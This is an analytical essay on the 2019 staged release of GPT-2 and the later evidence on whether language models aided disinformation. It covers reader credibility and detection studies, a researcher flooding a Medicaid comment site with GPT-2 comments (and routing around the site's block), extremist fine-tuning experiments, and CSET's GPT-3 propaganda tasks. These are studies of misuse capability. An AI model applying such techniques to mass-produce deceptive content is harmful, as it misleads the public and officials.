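# Were the Language Models of 2019 Dangerous Enough to Withhold? The Evidence Since GPT-2

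## What OpenAI feared in 2019 and how the fear can be tested

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue any passage a user gives it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019 and in the same post declined to release it, for fear that people would use it to deceive and abuse others. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November of that year. People who worked on the release were still arguing in 2024 and 2025 about whether the fear was justified.

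### The model and its release

According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post in which OpenAI announced GPT-2, the model learned from 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI chose pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, taking this as a sign that people found them worth reading. It trained the model only to predict each word from the words before it. GPT-2 could also summarise and translate a little without being trained to, because the web contains summaries and translations.

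A user typed an opening and GPT-2 continued it in the same style. In the best-known sample, the prompt was two sentences of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued the story with a named biologist from La Paz and invented details of the discovery. The results were uneven (OpenAI mentioned that the model wrote about fires burning under water), but they were much better than those of earlier programs of this kind.

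OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. A full release means publishing the model's weights, the file that holds those parameters, so that anyone with the file can run and alter the model without the developer. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the GPT-2 release, gives the order in which OpenAI published the four models.

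| Date in 2019 | Weights released | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a model contract for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a stronger detector |

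Older accounts list the two smaller versions at 117 million and 345 million parameters, but OpenAI later explained that it had miscounted.

In February, OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model, gave no date on which it would, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI recast the decision as a "staged release" in May, and by November it described the sequence in the table as a plan. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defines staged release as publishing a system in steps over a predetermined time, with the intervals used to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. The difference matters for any verdict on the decision, because withholding a model from the public indefinitely has greater downsides than withholding it for nine months and needs a stronger reason.

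### The fear, and the phrase that replaced it

In the February post OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could imagine for models like GPT-2:

- generating misleading news articles;
- impersonating other people online;
- automating the production of abusive or faked content for social media;
- automating the production of spam and of phishing, messages that trick the recipient into giving up a password or money.

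OpenAI added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate. It reasoned that text generators, together with earlier programs for faking images, audio and video, were making false content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, and that the public would have to grow more sceptical of what it read online. Political actors were already using automated accounts and paid teams to harass people and spread smears, and a machine that wrote coherent paragraphs would save those teams labour.

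OpenAI offered little evidence for this. It printed samples of the model's prose and reported that, after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write reviews with a given star rating and product category. That is a fair demonstration that someone could mass-produce fake reviews. OpenAI offered nothing comparable for impersonation. Jack Clark, one of the people credited on the post, conceded five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify each misuse on the list, and he named impersonation as a case with no experiment behind it. He made an exception for a comparison of machine-written news articles with real ones.

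Clark's account also shows that GPT-2 was only part of what worried its makers. They had trained the same design at several sizes and seen its abilities improve with each increase, so they also worried about the successors that more computing power would produce. The February post doesn't separate the fear about GPT-2 from the fear about the whole line of models. It refers to "systems like GPT-2" and to large language models in general, but the decision it announces covers only GPT-2.

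OpenAI expressed doubt about that decision, calling the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and writing, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time for discussion. Its longer-term aim was to start a debate about publication norms like those biotechnology and computer security had been having for years.

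The words "too dangerous" do not appear in the post; they come from newspapers. The next day, Cockburn (2019) reported in The Independent, in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, that the creators considered the software too dangerous to make public, but none of the OpenAI passages quoted in the article contains that judgement. The strongest refers to "concerns" about deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The phrase was still in use in November, when The Next Web covered the full model's release under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

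OpenAI contributed to the alarm in the press by withholding the large model for fear of malicious use while giving journalists a look at it. The Next Web that February quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that no researcher he knew of had seen the model and concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the story on purpose. Clark himself remembers the claims of 2019 as "very confident", which is harsher than the text of OpenAI's post deserves. The headline and the post still call for different tests, because evidence that GPT-2 was harmless would refute the headline but count for much less against the post, in which OpenAI said it was unsure and was trying something out.

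### What "dangerous enough to withhold" has to mean

Whether to withhold a language model depends on how much harm its release would cause, and whether withholding it would prevent enough of that harm to be worth the trouble. The possibility of misuse isn't enough to decide this, because almost any writing tool can be used to deceive.

For the first part a simple product is enough:

harm = *T* × *r* × *e* × *h*

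Here *T* is the number of usable texts that hostile people would not have produced without the model, and *r* is the share of those texts that reach real people rather than other fake accounts or a spam folder. The effect, *e*, is the average number of people whose beliefs or actions each delivered text changes, and *h* is the harm done by each such change.

To take invented figures, suppose a model lets a propaganda team publish 100,000 extra posts, one in a thousand reaches a real reader, and every twenty that do change one mind. The extra posts then change five minds. A model that writes ten times as much would change fifty, if nothing else changes. But if platforms remove the accounts before anyone sees the posts, *r* is close to zero and so is the harm, however fluent or plentiful the posts are.

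The first factor depends on three conditions. The text has to be good enough to use. It has to cost less than a human writer would charge, even after counting the labour of choosing among drafts. And hostile operators have to adopt the tool, which they may not do if they lack the skill or already have writers they are happy with. OpenAI's demonstrations in February provided evidence about the quality of the text and, by inference, its cost, but very little about adoption, audience or persuasion.

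The four misuses also depend most on different factors. Spam, which Solaiman and colleagues call a high-volume, low-yield business, has an enormous *T* and a tiny *e*. Impersonation can cause a large loss with a single message to the right employee. A finding that machine-written propaganda changes few votes is therefore weak evidence about fraud. A flood of fakes can also change what people believe, and do harm, without any single fake convincing anybody, if readers respond by distrusting true reports as well.

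The product is a simplification, and its factors are not independent. A platform may catch similar posts more easily when there are many of them, in which case raising *T* lowers *r*. Better text may persuade a larger share of its readers as well as costing less. The average can also hide a rare post that spreads very widely. These complications do not justify considering only the first factor, as much of the public discussion did in 2019.

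The second part is the decision to withhold a model, which is justified only if the harm prevented during the delay exceeds the losses the delay causes. Harm prevented is smaller than harm feared, because a determined group can train a copy. If half the likely abusers could get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding stops at most the other half. Meanwhile, people must wait for useful applications (Solaiman and colleagues list code completion, grammar correction and games among the early ones), and outside researchers cannot run checks on a model they do not have. OpenAI would add that the months between releases gave researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become warier. If that preparation reduced harm after November, the reduction also counts as a benefit of withholding.

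All these quantities have to be expectations based on what people knew at the time, because a precaution against a one-in-ten danger will look needless nine times out of ten. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead and a co-author of the 2019 report, made a similar point in March 2025, when he accused the company of rewriting the history of the release. According to Fortune (2025), he denied that the caution had rested on outdated assumptions about artificial general intelligence, and objected to a burden of proof under which a laboratory keeps releasing models until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He is right that the absence of disaster does not show the caution was foolish. Judging whether it was wise requires an estimate of these quantities as they stood in February 2019, and OpenAI never published one.

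### Added to what?

Many arguments about open models go wrong over the phrase "would not have produced otherwise" in the definition of *T*. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) supplies the standard term, *marginal risk*, which is the extent to which releasing a model's weights increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. People could already copy and paste fake news for free before GPT-2, so only the added risk counts against the model's release.

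Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps: identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources; establish the existing risk; establish the existing defences; look for evidence of marginal risk; ask how easily society could defend against the new risk; and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for programs that find security flaws in software, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

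OpenAI's February post, written five years before the framework, satisfies only part of it. The post lists the threats but not who might carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues added that only in the later report, where they sorted possible abusers into unskilled individuals, programmers of moderate ability, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. The post has a few lines on existing trolling but nothing on existing defences, such as spam filters and the removal of fake accounts. OpenAI was candid about its uncertainty, but it called for countermeasures without assessing any.

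The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The 1.5-billion-parameter model added a good deal compared with having no text generators at all, but much less once the 774-million version was free to download. OpenAI made the second comparison in November, when it reported that readers found the full model's output only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's and said this inclined it to release. It had reasoned similarly in May, judging the second-smallest model riskier than the smallest but well within the ability of others to build. A critic could fairly reply that small increases can add up to a large one even if no single step looks dangerous.

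Marginal risk alone does not decide whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh risks against benefits, leaves out what is lost by not releasing, and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Comparing the harm prevented with the benefits lost through delay covers the first two omissions. It does not cover unforeseen dangers, which bear on whether OpenAI was watching for the right thing.

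### Three readings of the fear

Clark's retrospective could support three quite different verdicts. He wrote that everything on the 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that it mattered less than OpenAI had expected. The list also missed the use he considered most disruptive, which was churning out low-grade content to earn money online.

The first reading is that the fear was *premature*, because GPT-2 could not cause the harm and the harm has not appeared at the feared scale with later models. The second is that the fear was *correct but early*, because the harm was real but came through later, stronger models. The third is that OpenAI *aimed at the wrong harm*, because the serious harms of language models lay somewhere other than automated fake news.

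"Premature" and "correct but early" both imply that GPT-2 did no serious damage, and differ only about its successors. A study of GPT-2 could refute both by finding serious damage done with that model in 2019 or soon after, in which case the fear was simply right, but it could not show which of the two is correct. That depends on what propagandists achieved with stronger models. Experiments showing that such models can write persuasively are not enough, because they don't measure *r*. Proof that propagandists use the models is not enough either, because an operation can adopt a tool and still reach nobody. "Correct but early" needs cases, or at least good measurements, in which machine-written text reached a substantial real audience and influenced it more than older methods would have. If adoption is wide and audiences stay small, "premature" is the better description.

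Anyone who predicts harm from "later models" can always point to the next one. Clark himself concluded that forecasters in his position could name the misuses but were poor at predicting when they would come, on what scale and how severe they would be. A prediction with no date or scale cannot be proved wrong, so this reading has to be judged on the record up to late 2026, by which time models far beyond GPT-2 have been in public hands for years. The evidence can also be biased towards reassurance. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums, and warned that this could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. The lack of visible activity is therefore decent evidence that unskilled abusers were doing little, but weak evidence about what intelligence services were doing.

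The claim about the wrong harm is compatible with either of the others, because the worst damage could have fallen elsewhere whether propaganda was overrated or merely late. Supporting it requires evidence of serious harm outside automated fake news, compared with the harm propaganda did over the same years. Fraud is hard to score because phishing and impersonation were on OpenAI's list, but the February post, and still more the newspapers, emphasized disinformation. Large losses from fraud would therefore support the list but count against the emphasis. Harm from something missing from the list would be a clearer mistake, and Clark thinks the flood of cheap commercial content was one such omission.

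## How well GPT-2 wrote and what misuse was traced to it

How often GPT-2 wrote usable text depended on the subject and on whether someone discarded the failures. OpenAI said the model succeeded about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on highly technical or obscure subjects, for which OpenAI gave no success rate. OpenAI also admitted in a footnote that it had picked the samples in its February post by hand, though it maintained that they were not too far from typical.

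A success rate of one half is good enough for someone who wants a single fake article. They can ask for five drafts, and if each has an even chance of being good, the chance that all five are bad is 1 in 32. It is a much bigger problem for someone who wants a program to post all day without supervision, because about half the posts may be nonsense. Most of the impressive results of 2019 depended on curation, in which a person picks the best of several drafts, so they are better evidence of what GPT-2 could do for the first kind of user than for the second.

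### News stories with and without an editor

The best-known credibility figures come from Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, founder of the organisation Politiwatch. OpenAI gave them early access to the larger models. They took the first one or two paragraphs of a real New York Times article, had each of three sizes of GPT-2 write 20 continuations, and kept the three or four most readable from each batch. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the chosen stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% for the 774-million and 1.5-billion models. The 75% figure was statistically similar to the ratings for real New York Times articles. One story from the 774-million model scored higher than the real article.

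Those figures measure GPT-2's output after an editor had discarded at least four out of five drafts, so they reveal little about the quality of the discarded drafts. Comparing only the best output of each model also made the models look more alike than they were. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that people had believed GPT-2's output to be genuine news nearly as often as New York Times articles, but did not mention that anyone had selected the output.

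Kreps and McCain then repeated the exercise without the editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, but nobody chose which stories to use. About 200 people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on four-point scales. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum from 1 to 10.

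The average rescaled scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the full GPT-2. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between the two larger models could have been due to chance. Before rescaling, readers gave the full model's stories an average of almost 3 out of 4 on each question, against about 2.7 for the 355-million model. The full model's advantage came mostly from its best stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model.

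In the second study, the average reader found an unselected GPT-2 story fairly credible, a better result than OpenAI's remark about needing a few tries would suggest. The study can't show how much curation inflated the earlier 75%, because Kreps and McCain used a different measure and reported no score for a real article for comparison.

The readers' comments help to explain why. Some caught glaring errors, such as a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars, and another that denied the United States its seat on the UN Security Council. Others praised stories for being well researched or for quoting officials. Many could not follow a logical thread, and several suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain reported that readers could spot factual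 and grammatical mistakes and still conclude that a story was authentic. Solaiman and colleagues add that readers gave more weight to plausibility than to accuracy and tended to explain inaccuracies away. The errors that OpenAI counted as failures were therefore less of an obstacle to deception than they seemed.

These studies tested a narrow case. The uncurated stories all started from one sentence by a professional journalist, on a foreign subject that few readers knew enough about to check. The participants were also better educated, more female and more Democratic than the American public, though the researchers expected the extra education to make them harder to fool. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) brought the work together in a journal article while Brundage was still on OpenAI's staff. It concluded that people largely could not tell the machine's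 news from human news, although reading the machine's news did little to change their views on policy.

### Spotting the machine

Finding a story credible is different from failing to recognise that a machine wrote it, since readers can believe a story they know is machine-written. OpenAI tested recognition directly in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. A program chose the outputs so that human selection couldn't improve them. The researchers also included a deliberately bad model for comparison. Around 80 Americans per model judged whether each article they saw was more likely written by a human or a machine.

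| Model | Parameters | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 160 million | 86% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% |
| GPT-3 (full) | 175 billion | 52% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the percentages leave out people who answered that they didn't know. GPT-3 XL is the closest in size to the full GPT-2. Readers were right about its articles 62% of the time, with a margin of error of about three points, so they did better than guessing, but not by much. For the full GPT-3, the margin of error includes 50%. The same was true for longer articles of about 500 words, which give readers more chances to notice a mistake.

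The XL model is only a stand-in for GPT-2, because OpenAI trained it on a different mixture of text and showed it three sample news articles before each attempt, which helped it write in the style of news. The order of the middle rows is also unreliable, since readers identified the 760-million model's articles more easily than those of a model half its size. The overall decline in readers' accuracy, from 76% to 52%, is much clearer. It means that machine-written news was already hard to recognise at GPT-2's size, and that a further hundredfold increase in size removed most of readers' remaining ability to recognise it. On quality alone, this supports the view that the 2019 fear was correct but early, although harm depends on more than good text.

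Skilled readers did better, but not by a wide margin. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these systems, cites an experiment by Dugan and colleagues in which passages began with human writing and continued with text from models of around 1.5 billion parameters. Graduate students in artificial intelligence correctly identified where the machine's text started in 23% of cases, against 10% for guessing. Solaiman and colleagues describe two other tests from 2019. In one, Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance at recognising machine-written passages, while university students who had first gone through examples together did much better. In the other, a tool that highlights statistically unusual words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

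Participants in all these experiments were told to look for machine-written text. People scrolling through comments in 2019 had no such instruction and little reason to think of it, so their rate of suspicion was probably lower than any figure in the table.

### A thousand comments on Medicaid

In October 2019 Max Weiss, working from a university in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the question in a real government consultation rather than a survey. US federal agencies must invite public comments on many of their decisions and consider the relevant ones. Weiss's paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, used a consultation on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

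Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments sent to 21 earlier consultations on similar proposals, and replaced the names of other states, their cities and their governors with Idaho's. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result and generated 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. The generated comments often included a made-up personal history in which the supposed author was, for example, a social worker, a diabetic parent or a physician.

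In just over four days, a program on an old laptop submitted all 1,001 comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 that the site received. The site began refusing connections from the laptop after 897 submissions, so the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss had put an identifying tag on every comment. On the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew them all.

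He also tested whether people could tell the machine's comments from human ones. Of 198 Mechanical Turk workers who took his survey, 108 passed a screening round in which the machine's comments were obviously bad. Each then judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 submitted by the program and 50 by others. They were right 49.63% of the time. They called the machine's comments human about 69% of the time and the human comments human about 67% of the time, so they tended to answer "human" and could not tell the two groups apart.

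That is a worse performance than readers managed with news articles from much larger models, and several features of the test explain it. Weiss had removed the bad comments himself. The comments were short and full of stock phrases, so the model had little room to contradict itself. The real comments were also weak. Some were written in capitals, confused Medicaid with Medicare, or still had "Insert Comment Here" from a template at the top. Participants spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. At that speed, one person could read the 2,082 drafts in about eight hours, which is little work for a majority of the comments in a federal consultation.

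Weiss kept 48% of the drafts he read, close to the 50% that OpenAI had reported for the full model on familiar subjects. But he used the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February. On a narrow task with plenty of examples, fine-tuning and a day of reading made up for the model's smaller size. This seriously weakens the argument that withholding the larger models prevented this kind of abuse.

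But consultations were already easy to flood before GPT-2. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received some 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content alike. By Weiss's account, analysts could recognise 96% of them as the work of simple programs that swapped synonyms in a fixed sentence. GPT-2 could hardly have added to that volume. Its added harm would have been making fakes harder to find among comments that officials are legally obliged to read, because it did not build them from a fixed sentence that analysts could identify.

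### From demonstrations to real operators

Weiss did no lasting damage, and other researchers also built working versions of what OpenAI had feared. Adelani and colleagues, whose study Solaiman and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned the 124-million model to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. (The best automatic detector they tried was right 97% of the time.)

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on a different kind of extremist writing: manifestos by white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist texts, and anarchist texts. They asked each copy to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, and generated about 50 texts from each. The results mostly kept to the vocabulary and subjects of the ideology. However, the white-supremacist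 copy once called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out its opponents' arguments in order to answer them. The experiment showed that GPT-2 could imitate propaganda, but not that recruits would respond to it, because the researchers had not yet asked any readers about the texts.

All of this evidence concerns what a competent person could do. To find people who were doing it, OpenAI watched forums where users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. According to Solaiman and colleagues, people there discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those involved showed little understanding of the technology, and the monitors traced their interest to the press coverage. A few announced explicit plans, but OpenAI found no direct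 misuse and no sharing of clearly malicious code. By November it had also seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing software for either.

OpenAI reported on misuse again in the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, about half a year after the full GPT-2 model became public. It had found fewer attempts to experiment since the spring of 2019, and no successful deployments. This time OpenAI had also consulted professional analysts who follow state-backed and other well-funded groups. They had seen no change since GPT-2's release in the kinds of operation that might benefit from a text generator. They thought such groups might not find language models worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models wrote better than existing methods, and ways of controlling what the models wrote about were still primitive.

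OpenAI gave another reason, which fits the survey results well. Even if a disinformation program wrote sensibly 99% of the time, someone would have to read all its output to catch the other 1%, which limits how far an operation can grow. GPT-2 wrote sensibly far less often than that, so an organisation that already employed writers had less to gain from having them sort drafts instead. This leaves open whether writing was a large part of such an organisation's costs.

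One operation from 2020 shows the same preference in practice. *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, an essay written in the months after GPT-3 appeared, describes trolls who ran a dubious news outlet as a front. They used AI-generated faces for its fictitious authors, so they had no objection to new technology. For original articles, they hired American journalists who did not know whom they were working for. This was risky, and some of the journalists later gave interviews that revealed how the operation worked. The full GPT-2 was free to download at the time. The group's preference for hiring strangers to write its articles is only a single case, but it is better evidence of the model's value to propagandists than any survey of readers. The risk of exposure also gave the group a motive to switch once the software improved.

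### The counterfeit consciousness papers

The most likely case of real-world misuse in these years came from scientific publishing. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) described published papers in which strange expressions replaced standard technical terms. "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a common statistical method, became "irregular timberland". They searched the literature for 30 such phrases and found the largest number in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established journal owned by Elsevier.

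Something had plainly gone wrong at the journal. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from about 161 days for papers from 2018 to 2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Batches of papers shared the same submission, revision and acceptance dates. Some papers cited literature that did not exist and used pictures copied from unrelated work.

Cabanac and colleagues suspected the use of a language model and ran the abstracts through the detector that OpenAI had published with GPT-2. It scores each text from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that a machine wrote it. Of 389 abstracts from papers the journal had accepted within 30 days, 81% scored 0.9 or higher, compared with 3% of a sample of 139,236 abstracts from Elsevier journals in the same year.

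On its face this looks like about 315 machine-written abstracts in one journal. But the detector's job had been to separate GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, and nobody had established what it would do with other kinds of odd English. Cabanac and colleagues checked one possibility, machine translation, using three groups of 50 abstracts:

| Abstracts | Share scoring 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|
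| Well-edited English abstracts from a respected mathematical society | 0% |
| The same abstracts, put through Google Translate into Chinese and back | 20% |
| Chinese abstracts, put through Google Translate into English | 36% |

Translation software can therefore trigger the detector even when GPT-2 was not used. It did so too rarely to explain the journal's 81%, even allowing for the small comparison groups.

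Paraphrasing software is a better explanation. One of the suspect papers, on nursing after heart valve replacement, contained a garbled paragraph taken from a description of a water leak detector. The original, written by a person, scored 3.53% on OpenAI's detector and the garbled version scored 88.22%, so garbling alone was enough to make the text look synthetic. Cabanac and colleagues found free websites that rewrite text in this way, and believed that some authors had used them to pad their manuscripts. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) also attributes tortured phrases to paraphrasing tools that authors use to avoid plagiarism checks.

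The phrases are also evidence against GPT-2. A model like GPT-2 learns to predict the next word from millions of web pages, where "artificial intelligence" is common and "counterfeit consciousness" is very rare, so it will normally write the standard term. A program that replaces words one at a time with synonyms can easily produce the unusual one. Some of the 389 abstracts may still have come from GPT-2 or something like it, and Cabanac and colleagues did not claim definitive proof. They uncovered real deception in a journal, and text-altering software was central to it, but the evidence that a GPT-2-class model (one of about the size and ability of the largest GPT-2) was responsible is weak.

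Cheats had already been producing fake papers for more than a decade with programs such as SCIgen, which assembles nonsense from templates. Cabanac and Labbé had estimated that about four in every million papers were of this kind.

### What the silence is worth

OpenAI's reports of no successful misuse are evidence that little was happening, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely investigators were to notice misuse. Suppose that in November 2019 there was a 50% chance that GPT-2 had been seriously misused, and that investigators would have discovered such misuse half the time. Out of 100 such situations, 50 contain misuse, and investigators find it in 25. They report nothing in the other 75, including the 25 where they missed it. Finding no misuse therefore lowers its probability from one half to one third.

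In general, if *p* is the probability of misuse beforehand and *d* the chance of discovering it, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* still at 50%, a search that would catch 90% of serious misuse but finds none lowers the probability to about 9%. If the search would catch only 10%, the probability falls only to 47%. Someone who started at 20% in 2019 would lower that to 11% after a search that had a 50% chance of finding serious misuse but found none.

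Nobody has measured *d* for GPT-2, and there is reason to doubt that it was high. An investigator had to notice the operation and then work out that a language model had written its text. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, both would succeed only about half the time. The second step was unusually hard because, according to Solaiman and colleagues, large platforms rely heavily on signals other than the text, such as shared internet addresses and the timing of posts, to find fake accounts. These signals can expose an account however well its posts are written, but they also mean that a platform could have removed a network that was using GPT-2 without ever learning that it had done so. The Medicaid website blocked Weiss's laptop in much the same way, and officials learned about the model from Weiss.

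Automatic detectors could not easily fill the gap. OpenAI's was about 95% accurate in tests with equal numbers of human and machine texts, but on the open web human texts vastly outnumber machine ones. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 of the GPT-2 posts along with 495 human ones. Fine-tuning made detection harder, and the Middlebury team found that Grover, another laboratory's detector, missed most of the text generated by the team's extremist models. But Grover almost never flagged human writing, so a few positive results from one network of accounts would have been good grounds for suspicion.

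Some kinds of misuse are also easier to discover than others. A spam campaign large enough to do serious damage would have left millions of samples, while a fraudster who used GPT-2 to draft a few emails to one company's accounts department would have left almost nothing for an outsider to find. But such a fraudster would have had the least need for the model.

Misuse by state services is the hardest to detect, and these services had the money and skill to fine-tune GPT-2 or train their own models. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not name the governments or say what the experiments were for. The analysts whom OpenAI consulted in 2020 had been looking at state-backed groups and saw no change in their behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a lack of discussion on a web forum.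 But the analysts were judging from the outside. If they had a one-in-five chance of recognising a state's use of GPT-2, someone who had thought such use 50% likely should have lowered that estimate only to 44% after the analysts saw no change.

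## How GPT-3 performed as a propaganda writer

Most tests of GPT-2 covered one kind of text at a time, such as a news story or a comment to a government agency, but a propaganda operation needs several kinds, from slogans to whole articles. In May 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report by Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova. They tested six kinds of text, mainly with GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the full GPT-2.

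OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights, but it let approved researchers use the model through a web page and gave CSET free access. CSET used GPT-2 for one task, but most of its results come from GPT-3, so they are evidence about the successors to GPT-2 that worried OpenAI in 2019.

### A writer with an editor

The researchers had in mind campaigns like the one the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran during the 2016 US election. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), they concluded that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole agency. They were more interested in what they called a human-machine team.

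In such a team, a person writes a prompt, often a short instruction followed by a few examples of the text they want, and GPT-3 continues the pattern. The person throws out the bad results and, if there are too many, rewrites the prompt and tries again. This goes further than curation because the person also changes what the model produces. In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, Musser explained that the best results came from many quick rounds of this process, and that the popular picture of a model writing entirely alone was misleading.

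With GPT-3, a prompt could also achieve much of what fine-tuning had achieved with GPT-2. The researchers built a mock social network, gave GPT-3 five recent tweets from CSET's own account, and got an almost unlimited supply of new tweets in the same style. Weiss, by contrast, had fine-tuned GPT-2 on nearly 19,000 comments to generate his Medicaid submissions.

CSET summarised the six tasks as follows.

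| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story, starting from a headline | Good, and consistently so after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A new version of a news article with a different slant | Reasonably good with little oversight, in a small study |
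| Seeding | New stories that could start a conspiracy theory | A good imitation of the style, with an unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Messages that turn members of a particular group against others or push them to act | Credible messages within minutes from a human-machine team |
| Persuasion | Arguments that change readers' views | Changed survey answers on two issues, after people had selected the messages |

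GPT-3 did best at reiteration. The researchers entered a set of tweets that denied climate change, and the model produced more. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reproduces one that attacked the campaigner Greta Thunberg as no scientist and accused her of having a political agenda. GPT-3 still tended to lose its thread in longer texts, but a tweet is short enough that it had little chance to. The standard was also low. Lohn told SC Media that, given what people generally write on the internet, GPT-3 could probably write disinformation tweets that nobody could tell from human ones.

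### Where the researchers used GPT-2

Elaboration was harder, because a story has to hold together over many sentences. The researchers gave GPT-3 headlines from The New York Times, The Epoch Times and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and had it write an article in the style of each outlet. They judged the results with a classifier they had built to tell the outlets apart. According to an article and interview with Lohn on CSET's website, GPT-3's imitations of The New York Times matched that paper's style only 52% of the time. Random guessing among the three outlets would have been right about a third of the time, so the result was better than chance but still poor.

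The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 for the same job, and the scores rose significantly. Lohn said this took half an hour of training and far less text than OpenAI had needed to train the original model. GPT-2 was the natural choice because CSET did not have GPT-3's weights.

This result bears more directly on the 2019 decision than any other in the study. With half an hour of extra training, a model that anyone could download did better on a propaganda task than a successor more than a hundred times its size. Access to the weights made up for a large gap in raw ability, as it had for Weiss. OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights therefore had some basis, even though the model was mediocre by 2021.

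But the classifier measured style, and a model trained on a newspaper's articles will pick up the names, phrases and habits that such a classifier detects. A story can therefore score well and still contradict itself. Lohn cautioned that the distinction between outlets rested on CSET's own classifier. He was also unsure how many propagandists wanted long articles, or how many articles they would need.

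GPT-2 was easy to run as well as to retrain. Lohn and Musser (2021) estimated in *Disinformation at Scale*, their slides for a security conference that August, that anyone could use it to write millions of messages cheaply or for free. The largest version was harder to use because it ran out of memory on Google Colab, a service that lends computing power.

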